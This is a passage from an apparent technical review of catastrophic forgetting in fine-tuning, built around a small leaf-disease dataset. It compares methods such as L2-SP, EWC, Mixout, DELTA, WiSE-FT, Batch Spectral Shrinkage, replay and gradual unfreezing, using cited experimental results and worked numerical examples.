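With very few labels, the problem might affect ordinary inputs as well as shifted ones. Fifty leaf photographs can't cover every direction in which leaf photographs vary, so many new photographs of the same kind will lie partly outside the range of the training data. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear probes sometimes did better than fine-tuning with very few examples, while fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once each class had more than about 30 examples. But in Luo, Zhang and colleagues' few-shot tests on plant diseases, fine-tuning did better than the probe. Having few labels therefore does not reliably make changes to the backbone harmful, even where the theory suggests harm is most possible.

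### Whether the model needed the lost features

A changed feature matters only if some later use depends on it, and changing a poor feature can help. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with a weaker pre-trained network, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% lower. This time, fine-tuning did better than the probe on both shifted images (71% to 66%) and ordinary ones (96% to 92%). The new training data improved features that pre-training had learned poorly.

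Even the BERT models that did well on the new task, RTE, had become somewhat worse at filling in hidden words. Mosbach and colleagues see no clear reason to preserve that ability for its own sake.

Losing features that help only in muddy fields won't hurt the growers if they use the classifier at a laboratory bench, but it could be their biggest problem if they use it outdoors. Much of this harm seems avoidable, since head-first training kept the benefit of fine-tuning on ordinary images and outperformed it on shifted ones.

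### Why the same training damages some models more

The same fine-tuning can harm some models more than others, so the labels alone do not determine the damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared copies of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the copies got steadily better with more pre-training. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy on 180,000 conversations to make it follow instructions. The copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens ended up worse than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on science questions. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

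All the OLMo-1B copies came from one pre-training run, in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later copies had trained at lower learning rates as well as for longer. To separate these two effects, Springer and colleagues pre-trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

When they added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights, predictions of general text worsened more in models that had pre-trained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. How far the weights moved depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the length of pre-training, so the longer-trained models lost more from the same amount of movement. Even with the best learning rate for the new task, predictions of general text after fine-tuning eventually got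 worse with more pre-training on four of the six tasks they highlight.

A simplified version of their theory shows how a better starting model can end up worse. In a linear network, pre-training learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Suppose the next feature should have a strength of 1 for general text and 3 for the new task. A model that has not yet learned it has a strength of 0, and fine-tuning leaves it there, so the squared error on general text is 1. A model that has learned it starts with no error, but fine-tuning raises the strength to 3 and the error to (3 − 1)², or 4. Extra pre-training causes this harm whenever the new task requires more than twice the strength that general text does.

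Forgetting also depends on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four language models with about a billion weights each on the same collection of conversations. They compared runs that had reached the same training loss and so fitted the examples equally well. Runs with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their features had rotated further from the pre-trained ones. On a second set of instructions, most of the forgetting happened early and then levelled off.

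Their explanation is that doubling a step roughly doubles how far the features rotate but less than doubles the reduction in loss. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the features by 1 degree, while a step twice as large lowers it by 0.15 and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes either three small steps, which rotate the features by 3 degrees in total, or two large steps, which rotate them by 4.

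How much that rotation costs depends on the model's sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the approximation

forgetting ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

Forgetting, measured as the rise in pre-training loss, is approximately proportional to κ‖Δ‖², where Δ is the change in the weights during fine-tuning and κ is the curvature of the pre-training loss in that direction. Moving the weights twice as far therefore causes four times as much forgetting, and a model with five times the curvature of another forgets as much after moving less than half as far. In tests on 60-million-weight models, the approximation usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, and it was least accurate at high fine-tuning learning rates.

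Rofin and colleagues think that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pre-training makes models sharper. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, two models that kept the rate constant for most of pre-training, sharpness stayed flat and then rose steeply when the rate began to fall. When the researchers fine-tuned copies of SmolLM3 saved during pre-training, using a fixed learning rate, forgetting rose at the same point. They tried to reproduce the effect by continuing SmolLM3's pre-training for 2,000 steps, with and without lowering the rate, but sharpness did not rise in either run. They suspect that the run was too short or that their different training data interfered, and they do not claim to have shown a causal link.

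Watts and colleagues provide better causal evidence because they set the pre-training schedules themselves. Among models with 60 million weights, those that spent less of pre-training lowering the learning rate kept more of their old ability for the same gain on a new task. Lowering the rate during the last 20% of pre-training gave the best model before fine-tuning, but lowering it only during the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best combination of learning and forgetting afterwards. A higher peak learning rate in pre-training also helped, even where it made the original model worse. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found more damage after longer pre-training, so the schedule and the amount of pre-training both seem to matter.

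Watts and colleagues also tested a method that reduces sharpness directly, called sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step it makes a small temporary change to the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖)

The constant ρ sets the size of the temporary change. Training this way tends to find weights where the loss is low and stays low at nearby weights, but each step needs two gradients and so takes about twice as much computation.

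They pre-trained two 60-million-weight models on 192 billion tokens, one with this sharpness-aware method and one with AdamW, a common version of Adam, then fine-tuned both on computer code. When the two had learned the code equally well, the pre-training loss had risen by about 0.1 for the sharpness-aware model and 0.5 for the AdamW model. The advantage remained when the two models had the same loss before fine-tuning, so it wasn't just a sign of slower learning.

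A shorter period of sharpness-aware training also reduced forgetting in a larger model. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either the sharpness-aware method or the standard one. The average benchmark scores before fine-tuning were almost equal, 42.9 and 43.2. After fine-tuning, the sharpness-aware version had forgotten 31% less than the standard version on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions, but no less on a music dataset. The sharpness-aware version also lost 40% less performance when the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each, which involves no labels.

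Someone with a finished model can't change its pre-training but can choose how to fine-tune it. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that severe forgetting begins above a critical learning rate, and that suitable settings give similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. Below that rate, smaller batches generally learned the new task as well or better without more forgetting, even though they required more gradient steps. The main findings also held for a 14-billion-parameter model. Most of the loss was on tasks where the model must write an answer, such as coding and mathematics. Some of the lost ability may be suppressed rather than erased.

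These experiments used far more data than the growers have. Rofin and colleagues' shortest runs processed 128,000 examples, and Watts and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on up to 10 million tokens. The results show that having many labels doesn't prevent forgetting, but they can't show how much a model would forget after training on 50 photographs.

One theoretical result suggests that a model trained with few labels might forget less. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a limit on how much a model can forget in each gradient step. The limit depends on the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss, so the paper proposes small steps while the loss is high and larger ones as it falls. If the same limit applied to the growers' classifier, the square root of the loss would start at √2.30, or about 1.5, with all ten diseases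 equally likely. It would fall to 0.1 once the model gave each right answer a probability of 99%, so at the same learning rate each step could cause only about a fifteenth as much forgetting. A network can fit 50 photographs quickly, after which further passes would change little. The Adam optimizer complicates this because it rescales the steps when gradients shrink.

The same reasoning may help explain why head-first training works. A new head causes a high loss at the start, when the backbone still has its pre-trained weights. Training the head alone lowers the loss before the backbone can change.

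### What remains of the argument

Few labels leave a model's weights undetermined, but so do many large datasets. A model can also overfit by learning chance patterns in the sample, which can reduce its accuracy on new photographs. Overfitting does not explain forgetting, because a model can overfit with a frozen backbone and can lose features while learning from correct, representative labels. There is good evidence that fine-tuning can change useful features, but it comes from large training sets. Whether those features are still needed depends on how the model will be used next.

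It is easier to defend the narrower claim that having few labels may make feature distortion more harmful. Few labels cover fewer kinds of input, so when fine-tuning distorts the features, performance may drop on more of the inputs that matter. The size of the distortion depends heavily on the starting head, the learning rate and the sharpness of the pre-trained model.

Testing even this claim would require an experiment that varies only the number of labels. A researcher could fine-tune copies of the same model on 5, 50 and 500 photographs per disease, with the same learning rate and number of steps, and measure several old abilities before and after. The number of steps must be equal because, with a fixed number of passes through the data, the largest set would get 100 times as many steps as the smallest, and the model might forget more because it trained for longer.

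## Regularisation towards the pre-trained model

A low learning rate and a well-trained head reduce forgetting indirectly. A more direct method is to add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its pre-trained state:

total loss = loss on the new labels + α × distance from the pre-trained model

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Setting α to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. With a very large α, the backbone can hardly change, so the result is close to a linear probe. The methods in this group differ mainly in how they measure distance from the pre-trained model.

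### Distance between weights

Ordinary fine-tuning usually includes weight decay, a penalty of (α/2)‖w‖² that pulls every weight towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argue that zero is a poor target for weights that already contain useful knowledge. Their penalty, L2-SP (for "starting point"), pulls the backbone towards its pre-trained weights instead:

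(α/2)‖w − w⁰‖² + (β/2)‖v‖²

Here w is the backbone's current weights and w⁰ is their pre-trained values. The new head's weights, v, have no pre-trained values, so they get ordinary weight decay.

Suppose the new labels alone would move a weight from w⁰ to w*, and the loss on those labels is a parabola with curvature h. With the penalty, the weight ends at

(h·w* + α·w⁰) / (h + α)

If α is 1, a weight with a curvature of 9 moves 90% of the way to w*, and one with a curvature of 0.1 moves only 9% of the way. The model therefore changes most where the labels give strong evidence and much less elsewhere. For the growers' average spot length, h is the number of measurements, and α = 4 gives the best mixing weight.

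Li, Grandvalet and Davoine tested L2-SP on a 101-layer convolutional network. They started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, or on a collection of images of places when the new task was to recognise indoor scenes. The table shows accuracy on the new task, then the percentage points of accuracy lost on the old task. The last column shows results for a variant that scales the penalty on each weight by how much that weight mattered for the old task.

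| New task and training images per class | Weight decay | L2-SP | Weighted L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes, 80 | 79.6 / 24.1 | 84.2 / 5.3 | 84.0 / 4.9 |
| Dog breeds, 100 | 81.4 / 14.1 | 85.1 / 4.7 | 85.1 / 4.2 |
| Everyday objects, 30 | 81.5 / 15.4 | 83.5 / 4.2 | 83.3 / 3.6 |
| Everyday objects, 60 | 85.3 / 16.9 | 86.4 / 3.6 | 86.0 / 3.2 |

L2-SP improved accuracy on every new task and greatly reduced forgetting, while adding less than 1% to the computation per step. The researchers measured forgetting by putting the old head back on the fine-tuned backbone, so some of the 14 to 24 points lost under weight decay may be due to suppression. But the features had also changed. In the deepest layers, the original features explained about 60% of the variation in the L2-SP network's features, and much less of the variation in the features of the network trained with weight decay.

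The weighted version comes from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They compare the penalty to a set of springs that hold each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most for the old task:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, the average of (∂ log p(y | x)/∂θᵢ)² over examples from the old task. If changing the weight barely affects the model's probabilities on those examples, Fᵢ is close to zero and the weight can move freely.

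Suppose a new task requires two weights to rise by a total of 2, and their Fisher values are 0.01 and 1. Penalising changes to both weights equally would raise each by 1 and add about 0.51 to the old task's loss. EWC would raise the less important weight by 1.98 and the more important one by 0.02, adding about 0.02 to that loss.

EWC penalises changes to each weight separately, which limits what it can protect. In the earlier two-weight example, a model had learned that inputs (1, 1) should give 2, with both weights at 1, and then had to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. Weights of 3 and −1 fit both examples. Both weights have a Fisher value of 1, so EWC with λ = 1 ends at weights of 2 and 1, which give outputs that are off by 1 on both examples. A penalty that used the full Fisher matrix would also reflect that the two weights can offset each other, and training would reach 3 and −1. But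 that matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or more than 10¹⁵ entries for ViT-Base.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. Penalising changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), it learned both. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. Without EWC, the agent's total score across the ten games stayed below 1, while with EWC it learned several games.

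EWC is still used ten years later, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) includes it among its approaches to continued training. For the growers, it has two drawbacks. It needs examples from the old task, which people who download a pre-trained model often don't have. In Li, Grandvalet and Davoine's tests, weighting the penalty preserved slightly more of the old ability but did not improve performance on the new task.

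Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, restrain the weights with random noise instead of an explicit penalty. At each step, Mixout picks neurons at random with probability p and temporarily returns their outgoing weights to the pre-trained values. It replaces each of the other weights with

w⁰ + (w − w⁰)/(1 − p)

which exaggerates the change so that the average over many steps is still w. For example, take a weight that has moved from 1 to 1.2, with p = 0.8. The network uses 1 in 80% of steps and 2 in the rest, which averages 1.2. The further a weight moves from its starting value, the wider these swings get and the more they raise the loss. Lee and colleagues prove that if the loss has a curvature of at least m in every direction, the average loss under Mixout is at least

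L(w) + (m/2) · p/(1 − p) · ‖w − w⁰‖²

This has the same form as L2-SP, with a strength that depends on the curvature. Neural networks don't meet the condition, so the theorem is only a guide.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 24-layer BERT on four small language tasks, with 20 runs per method. On CoLA, the grammar task, Mixout with p = 0.8 raised the average score from 38.8 to 57.9, but the best run's score rose only from 63.3 to 63.8. Most of the gain came from preventing failed runs. Seven of the 20 standard runs failed on CoLA, compared with six under a plain L2-SP penalty and one under Mixout with p = 0.7. On a larger dataset, Mixout and a distance penalty together made almost no difference (93.5 against 93.4). Mosbach and colleagues later showed that longer training prevents most failed runs without any regularisation towards the pre-trained model.

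Mixout reduced forgetting only modestly. With Mixout, a small network's accuracy on one set of handwritten digits fell from 99.2% to about 72% after it trained on a second set. With dropout, which uses zeros where Mixout uses pre-trained values, accuracy ended 4 to 11 points lower.

All three methods limit how far the weights move. But in few-shot tests by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, full fine-tuning barely moved the weights even without a penalty, so L2-SP might be of little benefit to a growers' association with 50 photographs.

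### Distance between features

Two networks can have different weights and compute the same features, while a small change to a few weights can alter many features. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *DELTA*, therefore penalise changes in the features themselves. DELTA works on convolutional networks, in which each filter scans the image for a pattern and produces a feature map, a grid that shows where the pattern occurs. For each training image x, the penalty is

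Σⱼ Wⱼ ‖FMⱼ(x; w) − FMⱼ(x; w⁰)‖²

where FMⱼ(x; w) is the map from filter j.

The weight Wⱼ is larger for filters that are already useful for the new task. To calculate the weights, Li, Xiong and colleagues train a new head on the frozen pre-trained backbone, remove one filter at a time and record how much the loss rises. A softmax turns these rises into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if removing a filter for rust-coloured texture raises the loss by 2 and removing a filter for dogs' ears doesn't change it, the two filters get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Fine-tuning can then repurpose the ear filter with little penalty. Unlike EWC, DELTA needs no data from the old task.

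### Averaging old and new weights

It is also possible to fine-tune without any penalty and pull the model back afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) do this in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, with a method called WiSE-FT that averages each weight's values before and after fine-tuning:

w = (1 − a)·w⁰ + a·w_ft

Setting a = 0 gives the pre-trained model, and a = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Trying another value of a requires no further training, and the result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the fine-tuned model.

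Like WiSE-FT, L2-SP mixes old and new weights, but the proportions depend on the curvature of the loss in each direction. With α = 1, it keeps 90% of the change in a direction with curvature 9 and half the change in a direction with curvature 1. WiSE-FT keeps the same fraction of every change, however strongly the labels support it.

Averaging can also undo much of what fine-tuning achieved. In the earlier three-weight example, fine-tuning moved the head from 0.25 to 0.80 and the first backbone weight from 1 to 1.25, so the model predicted the training example's correct answer of 1. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning gives 0.525 and 1.125, and the prediction drops to 0.59. The prediction for the untrained input (0, 1) also falls, from 0.80 to 0.525. The average performed badly because the starting head was nearly useless. WiSE-FT therefore suits models like CLIP, which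 can start with a working head made from the class names. An ImageNet model with a new head for leaf diseases has no useful starting weights to average in that layer.

### Suppressing weak patterns

These methods can also preserve pre-trained features that harm the new task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer*, call this a dilemma because preventing forgetting can worsen negative transfer. Their method, Batch Spectral Shrinkage (BSS), weakens the features they believe are harmful.

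BSS uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into patterns and gives each a strength, called its singular value. Suppose two photographs have features (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their shared pattern is (1.5, 1.5), and they differ from it by (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The shared pattern has a singular value of 3, and the difference has one of 1. If the smaller value fell to zero, both photographs would have the features (1.5, 1.5).

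Chen and colleagues first looked for patterns that don't transfer. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet, on indoor scenes. They used singular value decomposition to split the weights of several layers into patterns before and after fine-tuning, and measured the angle between matching patterns. In the lower layers, the patterns kept nearly the same direction. In the higher layers, only the strongest ones did. They concluded that the weaker patterns in the higher layers were not transferable. The angles are some evidence for this, but a large angle doesn't prove that a pattern was useless or harmful, because patterns with similar singular values can rotate a lot after a small change to a matrix.

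They then decomposed the features of networks fine-tuned on 15%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the indoor scenes. More training data made the small singular values smaller. Since networks trained on more data also generalise better, Chen and colleagues inferred that the weak patterns were harmful and that a network with few labels needs help to suppress them. BSS does this by adding a penalty on the k smallest singular values in each batch:

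η (σ₋₁² + … + σ₋ₖ²)

where σ₋₁ is the smallest, σ₋₂ the next smallest, and so on. In the two-photograph example, this would weaken the only difference between the photographs, which would be a serious mistake if one showed rust and the other scab. Chen and colleagues used batches of 48 images and penalised only the smallest singular value, with η = 0.001. The classification loss also resists the penalty whenever a weak pattern helps to separate the classes.

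The table shows average accuracy over five runs with ordinary weight decay, then with BSS added, for different shares of the training labels.

| Dataset | 15% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 36.8 → 40.6 | 60.6 → 64.1 | 75.1 → 76.8 | 87.2 → 87.6 |
| CUB birds | 45.3 → 47.7 | 59.7 → 63.4 | 70.1 → 72.6 | 78.0 → 78.9 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 39.6 → 40.4 | 57.5 → 59.2 | 67.9 → 69.2 | 81.1 → 81.5 |
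| Stanford Dogs | 81.1 → 81.9 | 84.5 → 84.8 | 85.7 → 86.0 | 86.9 → 87.2 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 86.6 → 87.6 | 90.0 → 90.5 | 91.2 → 92.1 | 92.8 → 93.3 |

BSS helped in all 20 cases. The average gain was about 1.8 points with 15% of the labels, 2.0 points with 30% and 0.5 points with all of them. With 15% of the labels, the car dataset had about six labelled photographs per class and the bird dataset had four or five, so these tests come close to few-shot learning. BSS also raised the average score of the 12-layer BERT on four language tasks from 88.0 to 88.9.

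In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues removed the weakest one, two, four or eight patterns from the features of dog photographs. Removing more patterns gave better results when labels were few, but could reduce accuracy when they were plentiful. This is good evidence that weak patterns can do harm when data is scarce, but it doesn't show whether they came from pre-training or from fitting noise while fine-tuning on a small sample. Testing BSS on a network trained from scratch would help to separate the two explanations, since any gain there couldn't come from removing pre-trained knowledge.

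These results also do not show negative transfer in the strict sense, because the main tests include no network trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues note that fine-tuning does much better than training from random weights when data is limited. Pre-training helped overall, and BSS at most removes a harmful part of it.

The evidence that L2-SP causes harm is weaker still. Chen and colleagues found that it gave more errors than weight decay on the indoor scenes, especially with few labels. But in their main tests, L2-SP did better than weight decay in 7 of the 20 combinations of dataset and label share and worse in 13. It was worse by 1.9 points on birds with 30% of the labels, and by at most 0.7 points in the other 12.

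This conflicts with Li, Grandvalet and Davoine's results, in which L2-SP always beat weight decay, including on indoor scenes with an ImageNet model. Their weaker baseline may partly explain the difference. On the full set of dog breeds, weight decay reached 81.4% and L2-SP 85.1% in their tests. In Chen and colleagues' tests, weight decay reached 86.9% and L2-SP 86.7%, even though the network was smaller. L2-SP may have compensated for weaker fine-tuning settings in Li and colleagues' tests, leaving little to gain once the settings improved.

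### Forgetting on purpose

BSS weakens patterns without identifying what they represent. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* proposes a method that removes chosen knowledge during fine-tuning. It takes questions from another task and has the pre-trained model answer them, because the original training data is usually unavailable. It then scores each answer x by how much it conflicts with the new task:

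FC(x) = ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − c·∂L(x)/∂θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θ denotes the pre-trained weights, θ* the weights after ordinary fine-tuning on the new task, and c a small step size. The score measures how far the model would be from θ* after one gradient step on x. The formula resembles EWC's, but Fᵢ measures each weight's importance for the new task instead of the old one.

Training then alternates between examples from the new task and high-scoring answers to unlearn, in a ratio of seven to one. Reversing the sign of the loss on these answers makes them less likely.

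The researchers fine-tuned Llama3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on each of five question-answering datasets while it unlearned answers to the other four. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| New task | Ordinary fine-tuning | BSS | Graceful forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 19.71 | 20.39 | 21.08 |
| Elementary science | 42.98 | 44.28 | 45.36 |
| Sentiment | 49.55 | 49.73 | 50.59 |
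| Dentistry | 36.87 | 35.51 | 37.41 |
| Psychology | 46.42 | 44.77 | 50.10 |
| Average | 39.12 | 38.94 | 40.91 |

Graceful forgetting did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all five tasks. It also did better with an 8-billion-parameter model. BSS helped on three tasks but lowered the average slightly, so its success with images may not carry over to models that generate text. The results have no error bars, and some of the differences are around one point.

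Choosing a single task to forget was less reliable. Accuracy on dentistry fell by 4.5% of its original value when the model unlearned elementary science, and by 4.1% when it unlearned psychology. Doing all the unlearning before any learning had a larger effect, reducing accuracy on elementary science by up to 74%, probably because it damaged basic abilities that the new task needed.

It is also unclear whether the method works by removing conflicting knowledge. Unlearning the highest-scoring answers gave better and more stable results on average than unlearning the lowest-scoring ones, which supports this explanation. But unlearning low-scoring answers didn't always do harm, so the score is only a rough guide to which answers to unlearn. The method also badly damaged old abilities, with accuracy on the task to be forgotten dropping by nearly 100% in about half of the pairings.

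### Replaying old data

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that keeping old knowledge can help with the new task. People normally use replay, which mixes general data into fine-tuning, to prevent forgetting. They expect it to make the model somewhat worse at the new task, since part of the training goes to the general data.

Kotha and Liang trained language models with 150 million weights on about 4 billion tokens in total, of which 4 million distinct tokens came from the target domain. They tuned the learning rate and number of repetitions for ordinary fine-tuning, then mixed extra steps on general web text into the fine-tuning stage. They shortened pre-training to keep the total number of steps equal.

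The right amount of replay lowered the loss on new text from all three target domains. Ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics, and 1.09 times as much for computer code, which was the least similar to the web text.

Replay also helped larger models on tasks that are probably rare in pre-training. It raised an 8-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy by up to 4.5% at navigating websites and by up to 2% at answering questions in Basque. In these tests, Kotha and Liang used substitutes for the original training data, which Llama's developers had not released. Replay helped less when pre-training had already included data from the target domain, and it stopped helping once Kotha and Liang moved three-quarters of the target code into pre-training.

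They suggest two reasons why replay helps. The loss jumps in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay may soften the jump or give the model more time to recover. Replay may also reduce overfitting. To illustrate this, they built a regression problem with 400 weights, in which the correct weights for the new task were close to the pre-trained ones. With few new examples, a model that fitted them exactly also fitted their noise, and adding old examples reduced the error.

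In this regression, penalising the size of the correction to the pre-trained weights, which is the same as L2-SP, worked much better than replay. In the language models, Kotha and Liang instead tried ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and it did worse than replay. Their experiments therefore don't show whether L2-SP would match replay in a real language model.

They liken replay to weight averaging, except that replay mixes data instead of weights. Replay takes more computation, because fine-tuning takes twice as many steps when half of them use general data. The growers could try replay with CLIP by mixing captioned photographs into training, but these experiments used millions of target tokens, so they can't show how well it would work with 50 labels.

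### Do changes in outputs predict forgetting?

L2-SP, EWC and Mixout all assume that smaller weight changes mean less forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this against an alternative, the change in the model's outputs on the new task. They measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y) ln(π₀(y)/π(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before fine-tuning and π(y) its probability afterwards.

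Their main experiment used a small network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It answered by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even number. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the pre-trained network gives probabilities of 50% to "4", 10% to "0" and 40% to "7". Fine-tuning could change these to 80%, 16% and 4%, or to 2%, 94% and 4%. Both changes raise the probability of a correct answer from 60% to 96%, but the first has a KL divergence of 0.64 and the second 2.31.

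Shenfeld and colleagues pre-trained the network on pictures of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. They plotted forgetting against each measure of change, fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
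| KL divergence in the reverse direction | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest stretch in any direction | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Feature change, straight-line distance | 0.55 |

Changes in outputs predicted forgetting much better than changes in weights or features. The result for Fisher-weighted distance is surprising because, for small weight changes, half this distance approximates the KL divergence between the old and new outputs. The researchers calculated the Fisher information on old-task inputs, and the approximation can break down when the weights change a lot.

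They also showed that changing the outputs less reduces forgetting. Training on the correct labels closest to the network's original answers caused less forgetting than any other method they tried, including reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from a reward for the correct ones. Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than training on supplied answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to find solutions close to the original outputs.

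In language models with 3 billion weights, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with weight changes only in the small network, so it's uncertain how much better it predicts forgetting in large models. They also can't yet explain why changing a model's outputs on the new task damages old abilities.

The finding matters most when a task has many acceptable answers, as in writing or mathematics with free-form solutions. Each of the growers' 50 photographs has only one correct label, so any classifier that fits them all has to change its outputs on them in roughly the same way. Choosing a solution with a small KL divergence can therefore do little to reduce forgetting.

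### When to preserve and when to suppress

Preserving pre-trained features helps most when labels are scarce and the features suit the task. Chen and colleagues' tests of DELTA fit this pattern. Compared with weight decay, DELTA raised accuracy on all five image datasets with 15% of the labels, but lowered it on four of the five with all the labels. With many labels, the model can learn which features to change, and the penalty hinders those changes.

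Suppression also helped most with 15% or 30% of the labels. These results are compatible because DELTA protects filters that are already useful, while BSS weakens feature patterns that hardly contribute. The next table shows the gain over weight decay, in points, with 15% of the labels.

| Dataset | L2-SP | DELTA | BSS | DELTA and BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | −0.67 | +2.60 | +3.80 | +5.15 |
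| CUB birds | −0.17 | +1.58 | +2.49 | +4.52 |
| FGVC Aircraft | −0.30 | +2.59 | +0.84 | +4.22 |
| Stanford Dogs | +0.36 | +0.41 | +0.81 | +0.88 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | +0.22 | +0.61 | +1.01 | +0.74 |

On cars, birds and aircraft, the combination clearly outperformed either method alone. L2-SP, which protects all backbone weights equally, did slightly worse than weight decay on the same three datasets. The combination's gains were small on dogs and pets. Chen and colleagues think ImageNet features already transfer well to those tasks, so there is little harm to remove.

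The trade-off is different for someone who also needs the model's old abilities. When Chen and colleagues added BSS to EWC on the shuffled digits, accuracy on the new task rose from 97.42% to 98.04% and accuracy on the old one fell from 96.60% to 96.46%. That gain is worth the small loss, but deliberate unlearning can harm old abilities far more. Replay is safer when suitable general data is available, particularly if the new task was rare in pre-training.

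For the growers, selective methods look more promising than a uniform penalty on the weights. But even the 15% sample of the bird dataset contained about 900 photographs. With only 50, a batch of 48 would include almost the whole dataset, and the weakest pattern in it might be the only sign of a rare disease. The growers would also have to choose the strength of each penalty without spare photographs to test it on.

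## Freezing the backbone and training a small part

Freezing trains a small part of the model and holds the remaining weights fixed, instead of penalising changes to them. Adaptation does not change what the frozen weights compute on their own, so any faults in that computation remain.

### The linear probe

A linear probe freezes the most, so the backbone keeps all its old abilities. Training is also simple, because the growers can compute each photograph's features once and store them, and the usual loss for a linear head has no poor local minimum where training could get stuck.

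A head trained on a frozen backbone can't repair misleading features or supply missing ones. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example using a network that predicts v·ReLU(Bx), where B is the first layer, v is the head, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose every entry of Bx was positive in pre-training, and the new inputs are the old ones with every sign reversed. Every feature is now zero, so no head can tell two inputs apart. Replacing B with −B would fix the network completely.

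If the inputs stay the same but every correct answer changes sign, replacing the head v with −v is enough. Training only the first layer can fail. The features are never negative, so a head with positive weights can't produce a negative answer.

### Unfreezing one layer at a time

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, proposed gradual unfreezing. They took a three-layer language model pre-trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia and trained it further on text from the new task. They then trained only the last layer of the classifier for one pass through the labelled data, and unfroze the next layer down before each later pass. Like training the head first, this lets the top of the network improve before the lower layers change. Every layer is being trained by the end, so the method can reduce forgetting but not rule it out.

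The table gives error rates in percent on held-out examples. "Graded rates" means a lower learning rate for each lower layer.

| Classifier training | Film reviews | Questions | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Last layer only | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Full fine-tuning, graded rates | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
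| Gradual unfreezing, graded rates | 5.39 | 5.86 | 6.04 |
| Gradual unfreezing, graded rates and a rate that rises, then falls | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

On two of the three datasets, training only the last layer gave more errors than training from scratch. That is negative transfer by the strict test, which compares a frozen backbone with a fully trained network. The last layer alone could not fit the thousands of training examples.

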